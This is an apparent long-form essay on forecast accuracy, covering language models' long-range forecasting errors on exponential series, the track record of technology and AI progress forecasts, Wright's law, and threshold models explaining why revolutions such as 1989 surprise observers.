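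More capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62. For comparison, the researchers created series that grew linearly and then crashed in the same way, and the correlation for those was +0.61. (An appendix describes this result as null, but either way, more capable models didn't do worse.) A crash alone therefore doesn't cause the reversal, which seems to require faster-than-linear growth as well.

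The scores for the separate percentiles show that the errors are concentrated in the upper estimates. More capable models recognize exponential growth and raise their upper estimates to follow it, but they barely change their lower ones. An exponential curve rises so fast that when the growth stops, the upper estimate may be thousands of times too high. The same mistake with a linear trend produces a much smaller error.

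When a forecaster estimates a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.1 times the gap if the result is lower than the estimate and 0.9 times the gap if it is higher. Suppose a disease causes 1,000 cases a day and that number doubles every ten days. If that continued, there would be 64,000 cases a day after 60 days.

| 90th percentile | Penalty if growth stops and cases fall to 500 | Penalty if growth continues to 64,000 |
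|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 | 55,800 |
| 64,000 | 6,350 | 0 |

The higher estimate is the better choice whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing, so a forecaster may reasonably give it and still score badly. Growth always stopped in the simulated epidemics because the researchers had built a break into every series, and the first 60 days of data gave no sign of when it would come. The weather records have a similar problem, since a sound forecast can score badly when a test selects cases by their outcome.

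That defense is weaker for long-range forecasts. If cases kept doubling every ten days for 210 days, 1,000 cases a day would become about two billion a day. Even someone who doesn't know what the numbers stand for should doubt that growth like that will last so long.

Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Greater size and assistant training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. Assistant training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between companies, whose models differ in many other ways.

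### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The researchers then gave the models real data, again without saying what the numbers represented. The last column of the table shows the effect of telling them.

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy | Effect of naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | Rose by 0.24 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | Became positive (+0.39) |
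| House prices in 19 US cities, three years ahead from December 2005 | −0.67 | Rose by 0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | None |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | Rose by 0.36 |
| Recent US influenza, 50 series | +0.14 | – |

The measles test is the most convincing of these. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had broken, but for measles they used every usable record from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. That gave them 1,339 seasons in individual states. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64. This advantage disappeared at about eight weeks, and by 16 weeks the more capable models forecast worse.

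Influenza showed no significant correlation in either direction. The researchers had specified the conditions for a reversal before testing either disease. They attribute the null result to influenza's slower growth. Even the most explosive historical outbreaks typically overshot by only a factor of three. The historical influenza test included just seven models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

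Telling the models what the numbers described helped unevenly, and some of the improvement may not be foresight, since a model given the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series may remember what happened next. The measles test is better evidence because one version of its prompt said only that the numbers described a communicable disease, without giving the state or year. With that prompt, the correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Knowing that epidemics end apparently helped the more capable models.

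When the researchers asked directly what was happening in the hyperinflation series, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, but they didn't use this knowledge in their forecasts. While forecasting Brazilian prices of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", then went back to extrapolating the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

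### Why yes-or-no questions hide the problem

On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. These questions differed from the ones the models had answered with percentile forecasts, so Merrill and colleagues also converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts by calculating the probability that each result would exceed a typical value. For quantities that can collapse, more capable models did better when the converted forecasts were scored with the Brier score (+0.50), but worse when the original forecasts were scored with CRPS (−0.51).

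The reason is that a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how far a forecast overshoots. If two forecasters both give a 60% chance of more than 2,000 cases, they get the same Brier score, even if one has an upper estimate of 64,000 and the other 64 million. CRPS also takes into account how far the forecast is from the outcome. On measles, more capable models did better at every cutoff from the lowest tenth of outcomes to the highest, so the penalty must come mostly from forecast values beyond almost anything that occurred.

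Which score matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to open an extra ward may only need to know if cases will exceed its capacity, but someone ordering vaccine needs a reasonable estimate of how many cases there will be. The contests in which machines have matched the best human forecasters consist largely of yes-or-no questions, so they would not reveal this weakness.

CRPS also has a drawback, since a few absurd forecasts can dominate a model's average. Several models had an average measles error of more than 100,000 cases. Yet across all the models, upper estimates were usually too low. A well-calibrated 90th percentile should exceed the result 90% of the time, but on measles at 16 weeks the models' estimates did so only 21% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90%. They were right to raise their upper estimates more often, but they raised some so far that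 their average scores got worse.

### Tests of later models

The 29 models in the study ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have released much stronger ones since May 2026. In November, Lee and colleagues published a rebuilt version of the benchmark with 24 models. This time, more capable models did better on Freeciv quantities at every range, with an overall correlation of +0.59.

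The longest forecast was now 150 turns instead of 210, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in May the correlation at 150 turns was already −0.36. The researchers also now scored each forecast against 1,000 replays instead of a single result, as with the vaccination questions. A forecaster who allows for continued growth therefore no longer scores very badly just because growth stopped in the one game used for scoring. The questions and the set of models also differed, so it's unclear from this result whether newer models have overcome the problem or the new test is less likely to expose it.

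Either way, the language models forecast poorly. The best one had an error of 0.402, compared with 0.070 for a simple rule that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. The rule had an advantage because the models were given only the game they were forecasting. Their upper estimates were again too low. At 150 turns, results exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time instead of 25%. The researchers found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles.

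Models made the opposite error when the November study tested them on rare events, overestimating how likely the events were. The study used a city simulator in which disasters such as fires and floods can strike. The 940 questions were about events that happened in at most 5% of replays, and in 1.5% on average, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. A model can thus overestimate the chance of a rare event it is asked about and also underestimate how far a quantity may move.

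More capable models also did better on the November study's simulated epidemic, with a correlation of +0.75 when there was no vaccination. The report gave the disease's properties, so anyone reading it could work out that growth would slow as the epidemic ran out of people to infect. In the May simulation, the pattern broke because people responded to the epidemic, much as they might respond to an AI's plan. The data did not include this cause, and the models had no information about when people would respond.

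### Allowing for the break

More reasoning doesn't seem to have solved the problem for the generation of models tested. Merrill and colleagues had run most models at their lowest reasoning setting on the epidemic and price data, so they reran three leading models on 300 measles series with much more reasoning. The errors at 16 weeks, which had been between about 520 and 630, changed by 22 or less, though GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at eight and twelve weeks. In Freeciv, the reversal was stronger among the models that reasoned before answering (−0.56), but there were only 11 of them. Nobody has repeated the test with the strongest current models.

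Tools are more promising where somebody knows the mechanism. In the November epidemic, a short calculation with the standard equations, starting from the figures in the report, beat 17 of the 24 language models. A language model that can run code could do this calculation itself, but in May's simulation the equations would not have helped unless it had also allowed for a change in β.

A general warning helped little. When the researchers added that "the current trend may or may not continue", the correlation stayed strongly negative for COVID-19 (−0.60) and hyperinflation (−0.50), and improved only for house prices (−0.26). A forecaster needs to describe the break and estimate its probability. Suppose that booms of a certain kind have a 10% chance of ending in any month. The chance that one is still going after a year is 0.9¹², or 28%, so the 90th percentile should still follow the trend.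 After 22 months the chance drops below 10%, and from then on the 90th percentile should lie below the trend. After three years it is about 2%. This calculation would prevent the worst long-range errors without any knowledge of what will end the boom. But the 10% has to be estimated, and for a boom unlike any before it there may be no good set of past cases to use.

Weather researchers can also simulate the missing cases. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes in the initial conditions that would send it elsewhere. They produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which usually means stronger winds. They found similar alternatives for four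 other hurricanes. Zhang and colleagues suggest training AI weather models on simulated extremes, so that the next record would be closer to their training data.

This works because forecasters can use a weather model to check whether an invented storm is physically plausible. Nobody has a comparable model of a currency or a government. Forecasters can still list ways a boom might end and give each a probability, but they may leave out the one that happens.

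## Forecasts of new technology, from the 1960s to AI itself

Lists of future inventions also leave things out, but some are old enough to grade. In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% met that standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

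Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds "give or take a factor of five", which allows for chances of up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 a better chance than that. A forecaster who gave all 100 a 90% chance would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But we can't tell how hard the questions were, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations' chances.

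Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but in every other field, fewer than half came true. He suggested that computing already had a sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could follow. Other fields had trends too, but *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) points out that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

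### What counts as a hit

Hit rates in later reviews range from 14% to 76%, largely because the reviews count different things. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the error in its date was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

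Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a more lenient test. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel. A technology counted as available if a working prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or an army was trying it out. It could have arrived at any time before 2020 and did not need to be in wide use. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

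The choice of forecasts also affected that score. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Some of the forecasts contradict each other, so at least one was likely to score well whatever happened. For example, one was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another was that an airborne laser would be able to destroy enemy aircraft.

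Judges who score a list of predicted inventions can also find only the forecasts that expected too much, because they never see the inventions that nobody predicted. An army whose forecasts all came true could still lose to a weapon that was not on its list. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this limitation may be much deeper than the others.

Vague wording makes grading partly subjective. Albright's experts disagreed most about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any exercise fad would satisfy. Grades also depend on who assigns them. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions and judged 115 (78%) entirely correct and three wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they rated a little over 40% true or weakly true. The futurist Andy Hines, who discusses the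 problem in *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), put his own group's accuracy at about 67%.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists predicted developments in their own field no better than other people did. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so Ogburn's success in foreseeing changes in women's lives may have been unusual.

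Method made more difference in Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. The forecast events were as likely to come early as late. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than shorter ones, but the 30% margin may have helped them, since it allows a 30-year forecast to be nine years early or late.

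### Extrapolating a falling cost

One of the most useful trends for forecasters is known as Wright's law. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell steadily as a factory gained experience. The law says that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

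If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. If a company has made 1,000 batteries and the last one cost $100, the 2,000th should cost $80, the 4,000th $64, and the 8,000th about $51. The timing depends on how fast output grows, which the law doesn't predict. The $51 battery is six years away if cumulative output doubles every two years, and fifteen years away if it doubles every five. The law therefore gives a conditional forecast of the kind that Popper accepted.

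Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They forecast the costs of 62 technologies from various past dates, using only the data available at each date. Wright's law did best, slightly ahead of the simpler rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules give similar results because output usually grows exponentially.

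Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the simpler rule's errors should be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). If each year's departure from the trend is independent of the last, the typical error is

error in the logarithm of cost = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of the yearly departures, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The τ term reflects new shocks that accumulate over time, and the τ²/m term reflects error in the estimated trend, which matters more in longer forecasts. With departures of 15% and 20 years of data, about two thirds of ten-year forecasts should be within a factor of 1.8 of the actual cost. For 20-year forecasts, the factor is 2.6. Farmer and Lafond found that errors for more than 50 real technologies fitted this pattern well, once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs.

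A factor of 1.8 is a large error for someone signing a supply contract. But a cost that falls by 10% a year drops by about 65% in ten years, so the forecaster can still be fairly confident that the cost will fall substantially.

Experts have often underestimated how fast energy technologies get cheaper. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts with those of trend models for six energy technologies. Costs in 2019 were within the models' ranges more often than the experts', though both underestimated progress on almost every technology. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar power would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

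Some trends are easier to forecast because people try to keep them going. *Better forecasts* describes how Intel and other chipmakers extrapolated the number of transistors on a chip and used the results as research goals. Their work toward those goals helped make the predictions come true, whereas Scriven's defiant chooser set out to make predictions fail.

### Jumps off the trend

Technologies sometimes improve suddenly, far beyond their past trends. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for these jumps in nearly 40 trends, such as the length of the longest bridge and the power of explosives. It measured each jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a speed record had been rising by 1 km/h a year and then rose by 50 km/h at once, the jump would count as about 50 years.

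The group found ten events that clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress on at least one trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, and the atomic bomb in 1945. The group found most of its candidates by asking people for likely examples, so jumps are probably less common among technologies in general. Still, anyone who extrapolates many trends for long enough should expect to be badly wrong about a few of them.

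A jump in a trend need not surprise someone who knows its cause. The George Washington Bridge almost doubled the record for the longest span, but it took four years to build and anyone in New York could watch it going up. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could explode with the force of at least a thousand tons of dynamite. They could foresee this because they understood nuclear fission, and someone with only a chart of past explosives could not have. They set out the calculation in a secret memorandum, so most other forecasters did not know about it.

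### Forecasts of AI

Early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records the 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That year I. J. Good, who had published Turing's method for estimating the chance of something new, thought that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably appear before 2000.

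Recent forecasts have more often underestimated progress. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they assigned to AI developments that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

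| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But a better language model tends to score higher on all four tests, so this was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

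### The Millennium Problems

The largest recent forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

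On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day.

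Forecasters had a better idea of who would solve the next Millennium Problem than of when it would be solved. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, users gave a 40% chance in December 2024 that AI would solve the next one. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. His timing was close, although OpenAI solved one first.

The wording of a question can make these forecasts look better or worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his forecast of whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Problem. The question required the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which it can do only two years or more after publication. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2% by 2027, but at 40% by 2030, about twice the median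 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. His 2% will probably earn an excellent score, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, that is evidence that the forecaster is bad, though not proof. Suppose we think it ten times more likely that the forecaster's 5% events happen 5% of the time than that they happen 30% of the time. The event is six times as probable on the second view, so after it happens the odds fall from 10:1 to 10:6. A second miss would make the second view more likely than the first, provided it didn't have the same cause as the first miss.

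### Other misses, and some hits

Todd lists several other misses. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

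Epoch AI found a better record among 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025 around a year ahead. The median forecasts were mostly close on benchmarks:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
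| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters came mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore probably more inclined than other forecasters to predict rapid progress, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. They also expected AI to worry the public far more than it did.

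Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their preliminary estimate in July 2026 was 75%.

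The answer also depends on the measure. A common one is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores can still overestimate what it can do at work.

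### Why the recent errors lean one way

Most of the misses on benchmarks and revenue were in the same direction. One fairly clear reason is that progress sped up around 2024, and forecasters couldn't tell whether this would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, faced the same choice in January 2026, when the best model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that took a person five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she forecast 24. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too low.

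Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, linear growth would bring it to 10% after another year and a half, while continued doubling would bring it to 32%. The doubling has to stop eventually because no score can exceed 100%, but forecasters who assume linear growth will miss most of the rise.

Forecasters also misjudged how much companies would spend. Cotra's well-known 2020 model of when AI would match human abilities was based partly on how much computing power developers could use. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that this model and a later one by Tom Davidson underestimated the growth rate of effective computing power, which accounts for both more hardware and better algorithms. Similarly, governments and manufacturers expanded solar production much faster than most projections assumed. A forecaster who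 knows how a technology responds to investment may still be wrong because the investment is hard to predict.

These errors do not extend to all new technology. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Among Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, those about information technology averaged 0.87, and those about physical equipment averaged 0.65. Physical technologies can also beat expectations, as solar panels did, perhaps because factories can make them in huge numbers and improve them with each generation.

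Earlier AI forecasts did not share the recent bias either. In 2016 researchers asked 352 AI experts to predict dates for 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers, on the whole, "just right". A list of failed forecasts compiled in 1975 would have consisted largely of predictions that were too optimistic.

Anyone who now raises their AI forecasts to correct for these errors is assuming that rapid growth will continue. In the simulated epidemics of Merrill and colleagues, the more capable language models' forecasts relied on the same kind of assumption, and they were worse because the growth stopped. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years. That would slow AI progress unless AI systems do enough of the research to compensate, and there is no past case from which to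 estimate how much they will do.

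## Revolutions and protest movements that came as a surprise

Technology forecasters can track costs and test scores, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a population is to revolt, and well-informed governments have misjudged it badly. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. The Wall opened on 9 November, and by the end of the year Communist rule had collapsed or was collapsing in most of Eastern Europe.

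The economist Timur Kuran collected evidence in *Now out of Never* (1991) that the 1989 revolution in East Germany surprised most of its citizens. At his request, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organization, asked East Germans in a February and March 1990 survey whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said that it had surprised them completely.

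These answers probably understate the surprise, because people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how likely they thought it was. Polls taken beforehand avoid this problem. West German pollsters had been asking since 1951 whether Germany would reunite in the foreseeable future. In the results Scheuch compiled in *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 7% answered "absolutely" or "probably" in 1983. By 1989, reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised people's hopes, but still only 23% gave those answers.

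Scholars did no better. In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that communist systems could not change from within. In the interview *Why did the revolutions of 1989 happen so fast?*, Stokes, a historian of the region, recalls that change was almost unimaginable until about June or July of 1989. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik came closer in his 1969 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?*, which predicted that war with China would bring about a collapse. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without such a war.

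### Private opinions and public ones

Kuran published an explanation for such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), seven months before the Berlin Wall opened. It starts from the difference between what people say in public and what they would say in a secret ballot. Hiding one's real opinion because of social or political pressure is called preference falsification.

In Kuran's model, people decide which side to support in public based on how others will reward or punish the choice and how uncomfortable it would be to hide their real views. The rewards and punishments depend on how many people are on each side. People ignore the benefits of a better government when they choose, because one more supporter hardly affects whether it comes about.

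Kuran leaves the exact formulas open, but a simple version shows how the model works. Let x run from 0, for someone who loves the government, to 1, for someone who wants it gone, and let S be the share of people who openly oppose it. Suppose that joining the opposition is worth S + x to this person, and that supporting the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) + r, where r is the value of avoiding punishment. The person joins when the first sum is larger, which means when

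S > 1 − x + r/2

The right-hand side is the person's threshold. With no threat of punishment, someone with x = 0.9 joins once 10% of people have done so. If r is 0.4, the same person waits for 30%. When a few people with low thresholds come out, they raise S, which brings out people with slightly higher thresholds, and so on. A regime can therefore lose most of its public support within weeks, even though private opinion has hardly changed.

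The formula also shows why reform can be dangerous for a dictator, since a lower r reduces everyone's threshold at once. Kuran thinks this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public. In September 1977 a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In December 1978, the month before the Shah fled, aides of the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out the following spring.

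In Russia the trigger was closer to an accident. On 23 February 1917 in Petrograd, people were queuing because of rumours of a food shortage, a factory had locked out 20,000 workers, and women were marching for Women's Day. The experienced regiments that normally guarded the capital were away at the front. Their replacements fell apart when they met the crowds, and the monarchy collapsed within four days.

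Hope of success may have motivated East German protesters, contrary to an assumption in Kuran's model. According to the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, surveys from 1990 suggest that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. But they were recalling their expectations after they had won, which would tend to inflate the expectations they reported.

### One threshold in a hundred

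The sociologist Mark Granovetter had analyzed thresholds a decade earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

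If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still throw a stone, but nobody would join, because everybody else would need to see at least two people rioting. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a furious mob and the second as bystanders watching a troublemaker, but a pollster who misjudged one person's threshold by one point could not tell the two crowds apart beforehand.

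The example seems to make collective behavior hopelessly unpredictable, but it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability:

chance of taking part = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m = 0.2, a person whose threshold is one point above the current level joins 45% of the time, and a person whose threshold is 20 points above it joins about 2% of the time. A gap at one threshold no longer stops the riot, because somebody with a higher threshold will usually join anyway.

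They then simulated 100 groups of 100 people, with thresholds drawn at random around an average of 25. Under the exact rule, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation, and the rest stalled. With the added randomness, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 got there in ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as hard to predict as before. Randomness in individual behavior can therefore make a large crowd easier to predict, which is encouraging for anyone forecasting a whole country.

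Randomness doesn't always make the outcome easier to predict. When too few people are willing to go first and everyone follows their threshold exactly, a forecaster can reliably predict that nothing will happen. With randomness, a few people sometimes act out of character at the same time and prompt everyone else to join. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Even a forecaster who knew every threshold in such a country could give only probabilities.

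### What public text leaves out

A language model trained on public text learns mainly from what people were willing to say. Kuran's diagrams show how much this can hide. He defines a society's revolutionary potential as the growth in public opposition that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start it. Here are four of his imaginary societies:

| Public opposition today | Expected opposition needed to start a revolution | Public opposition afterwards | Revolutionary potential |
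|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | Over 50% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 0% | Over 20% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0% | Over 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

All four societies would produce the same loyal newspapers and well-attended parades. A model with only this evidence would have to give them all the same forecast, however intelligent it was and however much more text of the same kind it had.

Real archives contain other kinds of text, such as jokes, letters, foreign reporting and banned essays. In *The Power of the Powerless*, which circulated illegally in 1979, the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window just to be left alone. A model trained on Havel's essay can learn that people hide their opinions under dictatorships. It would still have to guess how many greengrocers in a particular town would take the sign down, and how many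 others each would need to see do it first.

Text written after a revolution has the opposite fault. Kuran points out that people then exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime, and that historians pick out the strikes and grievances that fit the outcome. These historians pay less attention to countries that had similar grievances but no revolution. A model trained on their books might treat revolution as the natural result of visible discontent and predict far too many revolutions.

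### Would private data reveal the thresholds?

*Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will inevitably keep surprising the world. Kuran was less absolute in an earlier paper, where he wrote that a person could in principle discover the hidden opposition by polling fellow citizens, and that researchers might soon be able to track revolutionary potential. On this view, the obstacle to prediction is missing information, a weaker claim than Popper's about future knowledge.

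Some of the information existed in opinion polls that communist governments commissioned and kept secret. Every issue of the Czechoslovak bulletin that reported the results carried a warning that it was not meant "even for your friends and acquaintances". An institute in Leipzig surveyed young East Germans, but Kuran got its figures from a document that the institute's director handed out at a conference in 1991.

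Pollsters can also protect people who answer honestly, and one way is a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would like the president to go". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has said so directly. This method is less precise than asking the question openly. With 1,000 people in each half and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

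The Arab Spring showed that knowing people's private opinions does not reveal their thresholds for joining a protest. Protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010, after the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire, brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt within two months. Middle East Forum's *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* says that most academic specialists were surprised, although they knew the regimes were deeply unpopular. According to Good Authority's *explaining the arab uprisings*, neither protests nor discontent with President Mubarak surprised anyone in Egypt by 2011. *Never out of Now* (Shamaileh, 2019) adds that support for democracy was high before the uprisings and stayed about the same. People could not see how many others would risk acting, and they may not have known whether they would do so themselves.

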